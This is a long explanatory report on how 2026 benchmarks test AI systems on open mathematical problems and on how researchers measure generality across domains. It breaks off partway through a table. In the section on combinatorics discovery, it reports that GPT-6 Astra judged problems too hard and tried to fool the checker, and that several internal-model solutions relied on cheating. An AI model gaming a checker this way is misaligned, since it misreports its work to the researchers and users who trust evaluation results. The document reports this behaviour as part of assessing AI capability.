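Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is an example of a problem that specialists failed to solve even though it has a short solution. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points.

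Astra's proof counts something in two ways. It takes every ordering of the n points and counts the edges from the first point to the later ones. If the graph has m edges, the total over all orderings is

2m × (n − 1)!

because each edge has two ends, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orderings. An induction on the size of the tree then shows that, if the graph doesn't contain the tree, this total is at most

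(k − 2) × n!

Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges than that must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

The solutions to Problems 74 and 126 are also elementary. Astra found three distinct proofs for Problem 126. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown in 1934 that the number of prime factors grows at least as fast as log n, and the strongest of the new proofs raises this lower bound to √n. The exception is Problem 571, whose solution Bloom considers the most difficult of the five and expects mathematicians will need some time to understand.

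One would expect a machine that can try many unpromising approaches cheaply to find short proofs. But the test also favours short proofs, since a model has to write its proof in Lean before the money runs out. If Astra found long arguments for other problems but couldn't formalize them within the budget, the results would list those problems as failures.

#### Easier open problems

Human judgment is much more useful for comparing whole sets of problems. OEIS Open uses the same kind of test as FrontierMath Erdős, with Lean proofs and a fixed budget, but most of its 492 conjectures about number sequences have attracted little attention. Adamczewski found that, with $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent of the full set, GPT-5.5 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. On a random subset of 100, with $200 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44 percent.

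Claude Fable 5 scored 44 percent on one set of open problems and zero on another, where it had a larger budget. "The success rate of AI on open problems" could therefore refer to either figure unless the problems are named.

Bloom's choice of difficult problems probably explains much of the gap, but other differences between the sets contributed. The OEIS conjectures are about whole numbers, which makes them easier to express in Lean, and a model selected them as good candidates for automated proof. Adamczewski also expects that some of the Lean statements don't match the original conjectures, and faulty statements tend to be easier to resolve.

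Solve rates on OEIS Open rose by only about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Neither access to the mathematical literature nor a more elaborate agent made a difference. Adamczewski's simple agent resolved more than three times as many conjectures as a complicated DeepMind system had on the same set, though it used newer models.

### Solved problems that nobody has published

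An AI's failure on an open problem is hard to interpret, because the problem may be too hard for anyone. The First Proof project avoids this by using problems that mathematicians encountered in their own research and solved, but whose proofs they have kept off the internet.

The first batch of ten problems came out in February 2026. The organisers posted encrypted solutions, let anyone try the problems for a week and then released the answers. This round didn't work well as a test. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some submitted proofs were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done without a mathematician's guidance.

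They therefore ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the four systems they tested between March and June: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA and Princeton. The systems produced 39 proofs. Two or three referees, from a pool of thirty, reviewed each proof without knowing which system had written it. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it.

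For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's proof received one of the top two grades. Jiang and colleagues point out that this does not mean any one system scored 70 percent, because different systems may have solved different problems. Nine of the survey's authors disclose that they helped develop or lead one of the four systems. In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right.

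Referees can assess things that Lean can't, such as whether a proof is readable and cites earlier work properly. But referees don't always agree with each other. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused these proofs to test proof-checking software and discarded those on which the referees disagreed.

The third batch followed in October with ten new problems, all with known proofs of at most twelve pages. Each of five systems had 24 hours and one try. The referees' grades were converted to scores from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A wrong proof could score below zero for wasting its readers' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct proofs for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. Siege, which runs on Claude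 Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, so three of its five submissions were correct.

With only ten problems, these scores are very imprecise. Astra's score of seven out of ten has a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 93 percent, and the data can't show that ProofCouncil is better. Comparing the batches can't measure progress, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Even so, the lower end of Astra's interval is far above its 3 percent on Bloom's problems. Astra could prove many of the results that come up in mathematicians' ordinary research but few of the conjectures that had stayed open for decades. The conditions also differed, since Astra had web search on First Proof and didn't have to use Lean.

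People have solved every First Proof problem, so there is an upper limit on how hard each one can be. When Astra fails on three of them, it fails at something people did in a proof of at most twelve pages. An open problem has no known limit on its difficulty, and failing to solve one doesn't show that a system falls short of what people have done. But the contributors could only choose problems they had been able to solve, so even a perfect score on First Proof wouldn't show that a system can go beyond them.

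### Other collections of problems

In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang and Motwani (2026) present HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems from eight domains. The solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Most leading models scored under 10 percent. Some problems ask for an exact formula for a number known only to many decimal places. The program accepts a formula that matches those decimals, which is strong evidence that the formula is correct but not a proof.

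#### Open problems with AI judges

For *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 46 problems in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics from the research literature and gave seven AI models up to 12 hours on each. The problems had no reference solutions, so four separate runs of AI models judged the answers. On average, the judges accepted 14.0 percent of Astra's solutions and between 2.4 and 7.0 percent of each other model's.

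The judges disagreed on Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 15 of Astra's 82 solutions, Kimi-K3 accepted 13, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max accepted nine each. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the most lenient judge of its own solutions and the strictest judge of each of the five models from other companies. It may favour arguments that resemble its own, or it may be better at following difficult proofs. The eight Astra solutions that all four judges accepted are the best candidates for real results, but the judges may all miss the same errors. Li and colleagues recommend expert review but had not yet arranged it.

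Qwen judged that Astra had solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 mathematics problems. Li and colleagues attribute this gap at least partly to how the problems were selected. The mathematics problems include broad, famous conjectures such as Goldbach's, which dates from 1742, while many of the physics problems require extending a specific recent construction. Several of those physics problems are also largely mathematical, so solving them shows less breadth than the label "physics" implies.

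#### Rediscovering recent solutions

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether models could rediscover solutions found in 2026. In their main comparison, seven AI agents each had three hours per problem on 40 problems that had already been solved and had Lean statements. Without web access, the agents solved between zero and seven problems. With full web access, the best agent solved 27, but 167 of the 181 successes across all runs came after the agent had opened a page with the solution.

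Problem 152 on Erdős's list, which a DeepMind agent had solved by April, is typical. None of the 28 attempts without live web access succeeded, but 11 of the 14 with live access did, each after opening the problem's page or discussion thread. A reader who saw only the final proofs could have mistaken them for 11 independent solutions.

AI systems had supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, yet the tested agents could reproduce very few. A solution that one AI system found with an unknown budget therefore doesn't show that another model can find it in an afternoon. Of the 53 successes without live access, 44 came from three of the easier problems, which people had solved with short constructions and which had the lowest importance rating in the set.

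Some of the scores were low because the Claude and GPT agents typically stopped after a few minutes, although they had three hours. When Yao and colleagues made them continue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from zero solutions to four, and GPT-6.1-sol went from two to seven. A single score can therefore understate what a model can do in a better harness.

#### The tests compared

| Test | Source of the problems | Checking | Scores | Main weakness |
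|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 hard open conjectures chosen by one expert | Lean | Astra 3%, four others 0% | A model may find a proof but fail to formalize it |
| OEIS Open | 492 open conjectures about number sequences | Lean | 22–30% at $50; 29–44% on 100 conjectures at $200 | Most problems have probably received little attention |
| HorizonMath | 113 mostly open problems in eight domains | Programs | Most leading models under 10% | Passing the check is not always a proof |
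| First Proof, second batch | 10 solved but unpublished problems | Expert referees | Best system 6 or 7 of 10 | Very few problems |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 solved but unpublished problems | Expert referees | 0 to 9 of 10; Astra 7 | Very few problems |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 open problems in mathematics and physics | Four AI judges | Astra 14.0%, others 2.4–7.0% | No expert review |
| OpenFrontiers | 40 problems solved in 2026 | Lean | 0–7 of 40 without web access | Some models may have met the solutions in training |

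These tests use different models, budgets and standards, so ranking them by score would be a mistake. Astra scored 3, 14 and 70 percent on three of them, and the differences come at least as much from the problems and the checking as from chance.

### What all the tests leave out

All of these tests need problems whose answers a person or program can check. HorizonMath and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems are the most restricted, because both need a program that can recognise a solution. Lean can check general proofs, but only if the problem can be stated with the definitions in its library. A system that is good at problems with checkable answers and poor at other work could therefore do as well on all of these tests as a broadly capable one.

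Formalization also takes effort that has little to do with discovering a proof. The proof about unit distances in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but its Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. A model that found this proof during a $300 attempt would almost certainly have used up its budget before formalizing it. Probably the most impressive autonomous result of early 2026 would then have counted as a failure. The Lean tests also give no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a more famous open problem, which mathematicians often consider a valuable result.

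Some tasks may be impossible. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, for example, the required objects may not exist. Accepting a disproof as a solution removes most of this difficulty, but a conjecture may still be independent of Lean's axioms, so that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. If a quarter of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a system that scores 6 percent has solved 8 percent of the possible ones.

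#### Choosing questions

None of these tests requires a system to decide what to work on. *First Proof* (2026) describes its experiment as limited to the final and most clearly specified stage of research, when people already understand the question and the framework. Many mathematicians find the earlier stages harder. Litt, cited in *FrontierMath Erdős*, says that in his own work, discovering the right statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

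A benchmark in algebraic combinatorics comes somewhat closer to testing this. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, assembled 29 open problems that ask for a natural rule behind a pattern, without a proof that the rule always holds. One of their examples, which is already solved, concerns staircase-shaped paths on a grid that stay on or above the diagonal. There are five such paths on a 3 × 3 grid, and the pattern to explain is the polynomial

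1 + 2q + q² + q³

A rule has to give each path a number so that one path gets 0, two get 1, one gets 2 and one gets 3. Counting the whole squares between the path and the diagonal does this, and it works for grids of every size.

One could also assign the numbers arbitrarily in the right proportions, which would match the pattern without explaining it. A program can't reliably tell this from a real solution, so Cainelli and colleagues added an AI judge and still require a mathematician to review anything it accepts. Models often cheated this way. The researchers frequently saw GPT-6 Astra conclude in its reasoning records that a problem was too hard and then try to fool the checker.

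The public version of Astra produced no accepted solutions when given two hours per problem. OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of these genuine and found that at least four relied on cheating. The comparison suggests that tests of public models with small budgets can greatly underestimate what a laboratory can do internally, but it wasn't controlled, because outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's runs. The results also show some ability to find new statements, although people had chosen the patterns that needed explaining.

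#### Withholding existing theory

A test of whether AI can build theories would have to use a theory the model doesn't already know. Developers could train a model only on mathematics written before a certain date and see whether it invents a framework that people developed later. For example, a model that knew only the algebra of 1825 could try to explain why some fifth-degree equations can be solved in radicals and others can't. If it arrived at something like Galois's theory of symmetry, that would be direct evidence that it can build theories, which solving open problems doesn't require.

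The tests described here don't go nearly that far. One condition in OpenFrontiers limits searches to material from before the solutions appeared, and FrontierMath Erdős provides papers only up to 2022. These restrictions affect what a model can look up, but the model has already learned most of modern mathematics in training. Removing that knowledge would be difficult because later textbooks present old problems in the language of newer theories, so developers would have to exclude almost everything written since the chosen date. The remaining texts might be too few to train a capable model, and its failure could reflect a shortage of data more than an inability to form new concepts. A more recent date would leave more text, but also more of the ideas that led to the missing theory.

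## Measuring generality by breadth across domains

Nearly all the tests described so far use mathematics, so even a perfect score on them would not show whether a system is broadly capable. To find out, researchers have to test it in other domains, and they must choose what counts as one domain, how well the system has to perform, and how to combine results across domains. Two people who make these choices differently can disagree about whether a system is general, even if they start from the same test results.

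### Definitions of generality

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper on artificial general intelligence by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by their performance compared with people and by their generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A chess program can score very high on performance and still be narrow. The same would be true of a program that proved famous theorems and did nothing else.

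The grid separates depth from breadth, but it doesn't come with a fixed list of tasks that a general system must master. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supplied one. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. Each of the ten domains is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI. In October 2025, they published these scores for two OpenAI models:

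| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics because the tasks go no further than calculus, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points. On this definition, solving open problems is evidence of general capability only if the system also scores highly in the other nine domains.

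Dhar and colleagues measure generality as average performance over a population of tasks, without using a map of human abilities. They identify three assumptions that researchers often make together: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and that a real property called intelligence produces the performance. They keep only the first. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer can train and test it on all three sports without assuming that two of them represent the third, or that the robot has some "athletic intelligence".

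This is a good argument against inferring more from scores than they support. If a system has done well on a fair sample of tasks, also calling it intelligent doesn't help anyone predict how it will do on the next task. But the hard choice is now which population of tasks to sample from. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, which could represent the questions people ask chatbots, the work people are paid for, or the abilities in a psychology textbook. If the population consists mostly of theorems to prove, a system that can only prove theorems will be rated as highly general.

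### What counts as one domain

Hendrycks and colleagues modified the human theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and defined their ten domains from the rest. They also split long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in that version, into two domains. Merging these two domains and averaging GPT-5's scores on them raises its total from 57 to 61 percent.

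Leaving out physical abilities makes a much larger difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four cognitive domains (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning). A language model with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. Either choice is defensible, but the final percentage alone doesn't show which one the evaluator made.

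Splitting a domain can also make a narrow system look broad. Suppose a system scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in each of nine other domains. Its mean is 27, and it reaches 80 in one domain out of ten. If the evaluator instead counts ten fields of mathematics as separate domains, and the system scores 90 in each of them and still scores 20 in each of the other nine domains, its mean is 57 and it reaches 80 in ten domains out of 19. With 31 fields of mathematics, the number in the arXiv study of AI use, the mean would be 74.

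Counting mathematics as a single domain isn't obviously right either, since AI's record seems to differ between its fields. A sensible rule is to treat two subjects as separate domains to the extent that results in one fail to predict results in the other. Suppose the scores in k domains are equally spread out and each pair of domains has a correlation of r across systems. Their average then varies as much as the average of

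k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

unrelated domains would. Ten fields of mathematics with a correlation of 0.9 would count as about 1.1 domains. With a correlation of 0.3, they would count as 2.7.

### What counts as success

The number of domains a system has mastered depends heavily on the pass mark. In the scores above, GPT-5 reaches 90 percent of the maximum in three domains, 60 percent in five and 40 percent in eight. Someone could truthfully say that it covers most of human cognition or less than a third of it.

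The human standard is also less definite than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a college degree. Morris's percentiles are similarly indefinite, because the 90th percentile of skilled adults depends on which adults count as skilled. Almost any language model would beat most people at proving theorems, but not most research mathematicians.

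Evaluators must also decide how much help a system may have. A model that cannot store new memories can keep a whole project in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), and one that recalls facts unreliably can use a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition leaves open whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

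If someone only needs a job done, a workaround that succeeds is as good as the missing ability. But its success is weaker evidence that a system can handle new tasks, because the workaround may not suit them. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues expect long contexts to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience, as a lot of ordinary work does.

### How the domains are combined

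One hypothetical system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, and another scores 81 in all ten. The geometric mean in the table is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

| Summary | Nine domains at 90, one at 0 | All ten domains at 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 81 |
| Minimum | 0 | 81 |
| Domains at 85 or above | 9 | 0 |

The two systems have the same mean, but the even one has the higher geometric mean and minimum, and the uneven one has the higher count. The right summary depends on the purpose. If the domains are ten separate jobs, an employer can give nine of them to the uneven system and find someone else for the tenth. If each job requires all ten abilities, the uneven system can't do any of the jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this weakness of their total, noting that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for memory storage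 would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

The geometric mean has the opposite fault. If the uneven system's score of 0 rises to 1, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 57, although the system has barely improved.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single formula. He uses a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

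where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and for very negative p it approaches the minimum. Lower values of p allow strengths to make up for less and less of a weakness. Fourati averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. With the scores from *A Definition of AGI*, this gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent. (His ordinary mean for GPT-5 is 58, a point above the published total.)

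These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with 1 percent would give about 39. He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, and that these results are closer to his 24 percent than to the model's ordinary mean. But percentages from different tests don't share a unit, so this agreement doesn't support his formula.

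The same choice comes up within each domain. GPT-5 scored 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning even though it failed completely at adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that the domain score would be 19 percent with a weighted geometric mean and 5 percent with an unweighted one. Psychologists developed the underlying theory without AI in mind, which protects it from some suspicion, but the weights and the pass mark were chosen later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reasonably argues that evaluators should disclose those choices.

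### Factor analysis

Instead of choosing the domains in advance, researchers can look for patterns in the scores of many models. The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists devised for human mental tests. It works roughly as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its spread is 1. Each entry now shows how far a model is above or below the average model.
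3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
4. Look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations.
5. Decide how many factors to keep, for example by discarding any that are no stronger than those found in random numbers.

With one factor, the model for each score is

score = loading × factor + error

The factor has one value for each AI model, and a benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the observed correlations are very different from those predicted this way, one factor isn't enough to explain them.

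A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. It uses all the variation in the scores, whereas factor analysis tries to isolate the part that benchmarks share. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for a share of the total variation equal to

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 55 percent of the variance in standardized scores. A dominant component should therefore appear whenever models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

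### What researchers have found

Language models do show this pattern. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, and several studies have found one:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.
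- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of his benchmarks. (A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting.) The first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation.
- Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems. One of five factors accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared.

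The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Kearns's is a share of the common variation only. The average correlation between Zhu's twelve benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives 81 percent, almost exactly his figure. By the earlier rule for counting domains, his twelve benchmarks count as only about 1.2 unrelated ones.

Researchers disagree much more about how many smaller factors there are. Zhu's review cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. The number depends on which benchmarks are used and on the rule for when to stop adding factors.

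#### Construct validity

The correlations are relevant to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns explains that, for construct validity, mathematics benchmarks should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with, say, history benchmarks. If all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, researchers have no evidence that the mathematics ones measure anything specifically mathematical.

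If mathematics scores mostly reflected a general capability, that would be bad for the benchmarks, but success on an open mathematics problem would be a good sign of success elsewhere. The more the scores reflect something separate from general capability, the weaker this inference becomes.

Zhu tested this kind of separateness for four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. His structural test required them to form a factor of their own, but they did not. Only the first factor had an eigenvalue, a measure of the factor's strength, above the level expected from random data (9.53 compared with 1.79). The second factor's eigenvalue was 0.91, below its random level of 1.57.

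In his predictive test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the missing scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 percent, a small improvement, but a resampling check suggested that it wasn't due to chance. Unlike the structural test, which favoured one dimension, this test favoured more than one.

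Zhu thinks the two tests gave different results because they have different standards. With 96 configurations, a second factor must be quite strong to stand out from random numbers, but a weaker one can still improve predictions slightly. The advantage disappeared when he used methods based on decision trees, though these fit the data less well. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. Most plausibly, one dimension describes most differences between models and several smaller ones describe the rest.

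### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. It is based on the method Ho and colleagues used to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. The method is related to the item response model and predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope for that benchmark. A program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predictions match the published scores as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link them. This is useful because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once they become too easy, and early models were never tested on the new ones.

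The scores determine only relative positions on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130, and no value on the scale marks the point at which a model becomes generally capable.

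In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used principal component analysis to examine what a single number leaves out of models' benchmark results. The first component resembled general capability. The second mainly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools, and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

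This second component is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from mathematics to other work. Among models with the same general capability, those better at mathematics tended to be somewhat worse at agentic tasks. But this may reflect what companies chose to train for in 2025 rather than a lasting conflict between the two abilities.

### Does a general factor mean a general ability?

A general factor does not prove that models have a general ability, because factor analysis describes differences between models, not what any one of them can do. If three models score 10, 20 and 30 on every test, a single factor explains all the variation, even though all three do badly on every test. Rescaling removes the average score on each benchmark, so the analysis gives the same result whether the models mostly do well or mostly do badly.

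For the same reason, an ability that every model lacks can't appear in the results. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for long-term memory storage. If all models score 0 on a benchmark, its scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so researchers would have to drop it. The remaining scores could show a strong general factor even though the models all share a serious gap.

Test scores can be positively correlated without a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Charles Spearman, who had proposed a general factor in human intelligence. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 64 percent of the variation, although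 no general ability exists. Scores on the ten tests would still help predict results on an eleventh that drew on the same 100 skills, but they wouldn't be a reliable guide to performance on work that required other skills.

#### Similar models and similar tests

The models in these studies resemble one another. Most developers train language models on large collections of internet text, using similar designs and refinement methods, and some entries are the same model with different settings. Specialised programs like EQP or AlphaFold don't appear on language model leaderboards because they can't attempt most of the tests. If researchers could include a hundred such programs, each excellent at one test and useless at the others, the general factor would be much weaker. Its strength comes partly from studying only systems designed to be general.

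The benchmarks resemble one another too. Most of the tests in these studies use text and have answers that a program can score, though GDPval, one of Zhu's economic benchmarks, imitates professional work more closely. Zhu left his only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Under hypothesis C, a system is good at any problem with a precise statement and a checkable answer but poor at other work. Such a system would do well on most of these tests, so a general factor based on them is compatible with C as well as with broad capability.

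Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible example of an ability that the usual benchmarks miss. They gave ten models Raven's matrices, a test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. But even if all ten models contributed to that figure, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be substantial.

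#### Size and time

Larger models trained with more computing power tend to do better on everything. This alone can produce a general factor. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models released in the same month, but both improve steadily and each has a correlation of 0.9 with release date. Across all models, the two skills will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

Kearns and Zhu both tried to remove this effect. In Kearns's data, controlling for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, the main factor was closely related to release date, and adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of that change is very uncertain, with an interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

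Kearns goes further and concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion created by model size. When he built size into his analysis and changed the scale of the scores, the factor split into three, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. But he got almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 percent, when he changed the scale but left size out, so the split seems to come mainly from the change of scale. The average correlation he found was also 0.48 after controlling for size, so size can't explain the whole pattern.

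Even if model size fully explained why scores in different subjects rise together, models could still be getting more generally capable. A larger model that is better at law, coding and chemistry is better at all three, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for predicting whether scores will keep rising together. If they do so because developers make models larger, they may stop when a developer improves one subject by training on that subject alone. Proof checkers make mathematics unusually suitable for such training, so a surprising success in mathematics may come without improvements in other subjects.

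### Predicting unseen scores

Defenders of the general factor can reply that these objections don't matter much if the factor predicts results not used to estimate it. There is good evidence that general measures of this kind do. In Zhu's test, the average of eleven benchmarks predicted most of the variation on a twelfth. Kearns reports that Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three components. They used the components to predict performance on more complex tasks, fitting their formulas to weaker models and testing them on stronger ones. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or computing power.

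Kearns's own results also indicate that the common dimensions contain more than model size. He removed one of his 19 tasks, fitted a formula to the lowest 80 percent of the scores on it and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using his own method. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both predicted the scores far better than size alone.

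Haznitrama and colleagues ran a harder test by choosing tasks to measure basic mental abilities that standard benchmarks neglect. Each model's total score on three such tasks correlated at 0.86 with its average on the 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the confidence interval is about 0.50 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

This evidence shows that benchmark scores carry information beyond the benchmark itself. It is less helpful for predicting performance on work unlike anything in the tests. When Zhu predicted an economic benchmark, the eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks, and he acknowledges that removing all four at once would be a stricter test. Some of the success also comes from distinguishing old, weak models from new, strong ones. Release timing and scale alone predicted 46 percent of the variation, so the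 scores would be less useful for comparing two leading models from the same month.

A factor can account for most of the shared variation and still be a poor predictor by itself. In the same test, the first of Zhu's three factors, used alone, predicted only 11 percent of the variation, far less than the simple average did.

A rough calculation shows what one strong score implies about another. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, scores follow a bell curve, and a model is two standard deviations above the mean on one benchmark. The best estimate for its score on the other is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, with a 95 percent range from about 0.4 to 2.8. The model is almost certainly better than average on both. But it is being compared with the other models in the sample, and if they are all poor at the second kind of task, a model can be well above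 average and still be of little use.

Success on an open problem is a less certain basis for predicting performance in other domains than a benchmark score is. None of these factor studies tests systems on open problems, so nobody has estimated how strongly success on them depends on the general factor. A proof is also a single result, often announced by a company because the attempt succeeded, whereas a benchmark score averages over many questions. A prediction of a system's performance in law or medicine that relies on the general factor should therefore start from the system's scores on a broad set of tests and give the proof only a little additional weight.

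## How systems that solve open problems perform on other work

The factor studies don't include open problems, but some models that have solved such problems have also been tested in other fields. GPT-6 Astra solved five of Bloom's 65 hard Erdős problems, and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 percent of a sample of more obscure conjectures. Both now have successors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for users' hardest projects.

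### Scores outside mathematics

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the company's results for that model with figures for rival models, including Fable 5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.2. The independent scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, and two sets of outside results for GPT-6.2 Astra that thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A dash means none of these sources gives a score.

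| Work | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | From an AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | – | 70.3% | – | No |
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | – | 100.0% | – | No |
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | – | – | – | Yes |
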